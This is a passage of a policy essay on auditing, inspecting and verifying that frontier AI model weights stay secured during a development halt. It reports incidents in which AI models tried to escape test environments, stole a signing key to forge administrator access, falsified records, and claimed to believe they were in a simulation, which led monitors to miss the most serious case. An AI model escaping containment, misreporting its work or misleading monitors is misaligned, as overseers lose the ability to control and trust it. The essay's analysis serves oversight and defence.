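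Both companies have since added layers of defence. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. Its software now blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person. Before each evaluation, outside testers must confirm that the environment is closed, let the model try to break out under close supervision, and check that the task is solvable, because models given impossible tasks tend to look for a way round them. OpenAI put two independent layers of network isolation around risky work, and its monitors can now page staff at any hour. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

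OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but the company is judging the monitoring on an incident it already understands. A vault or a cap on outgoing data also depends on a belief about what cannot get out, which can be wrong in the same ways.

### What an independent audit can show

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check developers' security claims using non-public information. They define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. At AAL-2, auditors get more access and examine the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something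 important only at AAL-4. Lawfare calls this level "treaty-grade verification". No audit available today could therefore assure a halt authority that a company has no hidden copy of a model.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A finding about an offline vault should last longer, because little in it changes between visits.

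The review of OpenAI's incident shows how the terms of access can limit an outside check. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist. The reviewers took no payment and praise the company's cooperation. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed questions did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the company's own investigation. The reviewers could not run the main model involved and depended on OpenAI to supply the data.

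The reviewers also had to allow for false records. Models had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the reviewers found was a small test. There was so much material that the reviewers used another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it misled them.

Wijk and colleagues checked whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts by taking 100 random messages that the models had exchanged and looking for the transcript that produced each one. They concluded that the models in their set accounted for well over 95% of the message traffic, but that the transcripts, most of which had small parts missing, recorded only a little over 90% of it. During a halt, an inspector could check an inventory of weights in the same way, by picking random entries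 from backup logs or cloud bills and asking the company to account for each.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It lasts eight weeks with an option to extend, covers records from outside the incident period, and lets employees share confidential information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents across the industry and wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

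Outsiders get less information through public pressure. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained to Anthropic in September that it had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions in an earlier letter. Anthropic had said that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incidents, and Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this claim without the logs. Anthropic later published a much fuller account and one transcript. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, because it now thinks it was too quick to accept the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation.

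### Simulated attacks, attestation and incident reports

A simulated attack tests the defences instead of the paperwork. The holder hires a team to steal a dummy file as large as the weights. If the team succeeds, the weakness is beyond dispute. If it fails, the result says something only about attackers no better than the team. When every attempt fails, the number of attempts, *n*, needed to show with 95% confidence that fewer than a share *q* of similar attempts would succeed is

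*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *q*)

For *q* = 5% the team needs 59 failures in a row, and for 0.5% it needs 598. Human teams can't make that many serious attempts, but AI models might. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly. Copies of one model tend to overlook the same things, so their attempts are not really independent, and the team would need more failures than these figures.

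Attestation is a chip's signed statement of the software it is running. It can't show whether another machine also holds the weights, and the signature is only as trustworthy as the key behind it. In OpenAI's incident, models obtained a server's signing key and used it to make administrator passes that the server accepted as genuine. An attestation key inside a chip is much harder to extract than that server's key, but a state with physical access to the chip would have a better chance of extracting it.

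In principle, a chip can also attest to which model it is running. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) of MIRI says that today's proprietary hardware and software make this difficult. Scher compares it with the digital locks on films and music, which have a poor record.

Incident reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed and passed on. Sabin reports that Irregular's clients knew of the shared problem by late July, but Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until 18 September. A halt authority should require immediate confidential reports and treat a long period without any as a reason to test the monitoring.

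### What the law requires in December 2026

Most current law asks large developers to describe their security instead of telling them how good it must be.

| Law | Status | Does it set a security level? | Reports and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No, developers publish their own frameworks | Incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, developers publish their own frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours |
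| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No fixed level | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against the largest models since August 2026 | Requires "adequate" protection, with no fixed level | The European Commission can evaluate models |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developers set a goal that must cover certain attackers | Reports of serious security breaches within five days |

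SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to say how they protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering, and to do what they said. A company can comply by promising only modest protection. The law also counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer that lost a model to foreign espionage might not have to report it.

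New York's law is similar but requires faster reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of securing a data centre. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If auditors measure each company against its own framework, a company with a weak framework could still pass.

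The EU comes closest to a real standard. The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk and for the hardware they run on. Developers can sign its code of practice to show compliance, and the code calls for each signatory to name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. RAND's SL3 covers roughly the same attackers. The protection Anthropic describes publicly does not cover sophisticated insiders, so a regulator would have good reason to ask whether it is adequate.

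The Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the test incidents. Some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such testing from the Act. If they are right, the Act may also barely cover models that a company never releases.

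Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
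- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluators inside companies would be the most useful of these ideas for a halt, because requiring approval before release doesn't address stolen or unreleased models. None of the state or EU laws requires a company to account for every copy of its weights, so a government that began a halt now would need new powers to demand an inventory.

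### Inspecting a vault without learning how to rob it

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an agreement between rival states can depend on how well they can verify it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* by what they require from the other state. A state can use satellites and spies without permission, but it needs consent to inspect a site, and some methods need special hardware.

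Inspection conflicts with secrecy. An inspector who learns where the guards stand, who holds the keys and which software controls the doors has learned much of what a thief needs. The host will suspect, perhaps correctly, that some inspectors are spies.

For a model in storage, the two sides can avoid most of this conflict. The host declares each model and gives inspectors the digital fingerprint of its encrypted file. The fingerprint is a few dozen bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the weights. Inspectors visit the vault, watch an offline machine compute the fingerprint of each drive, compare the results with the declaration, and put their own seals on the cabinet. On later visits they check the seals and repeat the comparison with a few drives chosen at random. They never need the key or a readable copy, and they see only one room of the site.

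A matching fingerprint shows that the file has not changed, but the file could have been random numbers from the start. To rule this out, the host can decrypt the file on an isolated machine that both sides have examined. The machine runs the model on questions the inspectors chose, compares the answers with those they recorded while the model was still in service, and displays only "match" or "no match". Afterwards, the two sides destroy the machine's storage together. Each side still has to trust that the other did not tamper with the machine, so preparing it will take longer than running the test.

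Scher applies the same principle to computer code. An AI system would read an organisation's code and experiment logs and report to human inspectors only what bears on compliance, for example that a program contains a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to make sure that the review happens every time and that nobody can fool the AI system, which may not be hard to do. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, it found that the monitors would have missed the most serious one, because they would have concluded from the model's written reasoning that the model was in a simulated environment.

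Working sites need closer supervision than vaults. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests the same for organisations likely to break a ban on AI research. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict secrecy agreement. Sites that do less work have fewer secrets to protect, so a halt that moves dangerous models into vaults also makes them easier to inspect.

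### What inspectors can confirm

Inspectors can do the most with chips because they are physical objects that need buildings and electricity. MIRI's summary of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three things worth knowing: where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues builds on this by capping training and restricting some research.

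At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips, compare the number with sales records, and then monitor how the chips behave. Training and inference differ in power draw and memory use, so software may be able to tell them apart without reading anyone's data. Telling permitted research from forbidden research is much harder, since both may look like ordinary small experiments.

Scher thinks reviews of training code are especially valuable. A country might develop a better training method in a small secret laboratory, but it would want to use the method in its largest data centres to get the full benefit. Inspectors who check the code there for unknown methods could stop the country from using the discovery at scale, or at least force it to build a large secret site as well.

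Scher considers whistleblowing channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements by employees straightforward to introduce, but monitoring how chips are used still needs a lot of research.

### The copy that nobody declared

No inspection can prove that a country has not kept a secret copy of a model. Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium a plant received with what it shipped and stored, and investigate if some is missing. Copying a file uses nothing up, so it leaves no shortfall for inspectors to find. Someone may also have made the copy years before the agreement, on a drive that was never listed.

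Inspectors can still look for signs of a hidden copy, though a country that only stores its copy would give none. A country that uses its copy might suddenly publish better software or release a model stronger than its declared training could explain. Scher suggests outside tests for such unexplained gains, but concedes that the results would not be proof because nobody can predict a model's abilities well enough from the inputs.

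People are often the best source of information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. This works better when more people know the secret. If each person has an independent 1% chance per year of talking, a secret shared by five people has about a 5% chance of coming out in a year, and one shared by 500 has a 99% chance. The 1% is only an illustration, and a government would choose its most loyal staff. Informants are therefore less likely to expose a drive kept in a safe, which very few people need to know about, than a secret research programme, which has so far needed many people.

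An agreement could also give inspectors the right to visit undeclared places. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal. No member has ever requested one, which suggests that governments find such a request politically damaging. Even if a government did request an inspection under an AI agreement, inspectors might have to find a copy of a model on a storage device small enough to fit in a pocket.

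### Whether monitoring chips can make up for hidden copies

A hidden copy does nothing until somebody runs it, so the danger depends on how many chips a country could hide. The table is based on chips like NVIDIA's H100, each drawing 700 watts and performing a thousand trillion useful operations a second, a speed that favors a country that is cheating. Each copy is a model with 320 billion weights, the size of GLM-5.3, stored at 8 bits per weight. The training run takes 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model.

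| Hidden chips | Power for the chips | Copies running | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 | About 200 years |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 125 | About 3 years |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1,250 | About 4 months |
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 12,500 | About 12 days |

The draft agreement would allow clusters of up to 16 chips outside monitored sites. A cluster of 16 uses about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car, and nobody can find every such cluster. But a site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide from satellites and from the companies that supply its power equipment.

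The difficult cases lie in between. If a country owns a million chips and inspectors find 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could still finish the training run in four months. Monitoring therefore has to be nearly complete to make up for hidden copies. Scher concludes the same about inference, where monitoring gives high confidence only if it covers nearly all the relevant clusters.

Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem in verification, and thinks they become more dangerous once models can do most AI research themselves. Until then, a secret project needs both rare experts and chips, so inspectors have two chances to find it. Afterwards it needs only chips, and perhaps not many. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide.

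Chip monitoring can therefore compensate for hidden copies of today's weaker models, at least for some years and against large projects. It does much less against a model that can already improve AI on its own, which is another reason to start a halt before such a model exists. It does almost nothing against misuse that needs only one server.

### Doubts about any agreement

Sceptics say that a treaty that can't rule out cheating rewards it, because an honest country could lock up its best models while a rival secretly keeps one running, and find out too late. The usual answer from arms control is that inspectors only need to catch violations that would give a decisive advantage, and catch them early enough for others to respond. That answer is reasonable if a hidden model improves slowly, but inspectors might not have time if it could improve itself within months on a few thousand chips.

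This doubt also affects whether governments delete dangerous models. A country that suspects its rival of hiding a copy will not want to destroy its own, so weak verification pushes governments towards keeping models in vaults. It is realistic to expect both sides to delete their models only when neither thinks the other's hidden copy would matter much, which again depends on control of chips.

A government that wants to suppress dissent could also misuse the inspectors' tools, such as rewards for informing on colleagues and software that monitors researchers' computers. Scher accepts that some of these mechanisms could be used for political repression or to block legitimate research, and would design the automated ones to pass material to a human only when necessary. Scher also notes that whistleblowing channels carry little of this risk. A narrow definition of forbidden research would help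 too, because inspectors would then have reason to watch only thousands of specialists, not everyone who writes software.

Defenders of verification can add that most people obey the law. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though the figure is speculative and assumes credible enforcement. Famous researchers and companies with shareholders would mostly stop, so intelligence services could concentrate on a few governments and a small number of determined individuals. The governments would be harder to monitor because they can hide a site, guard it well and order its staff to keep quiet.
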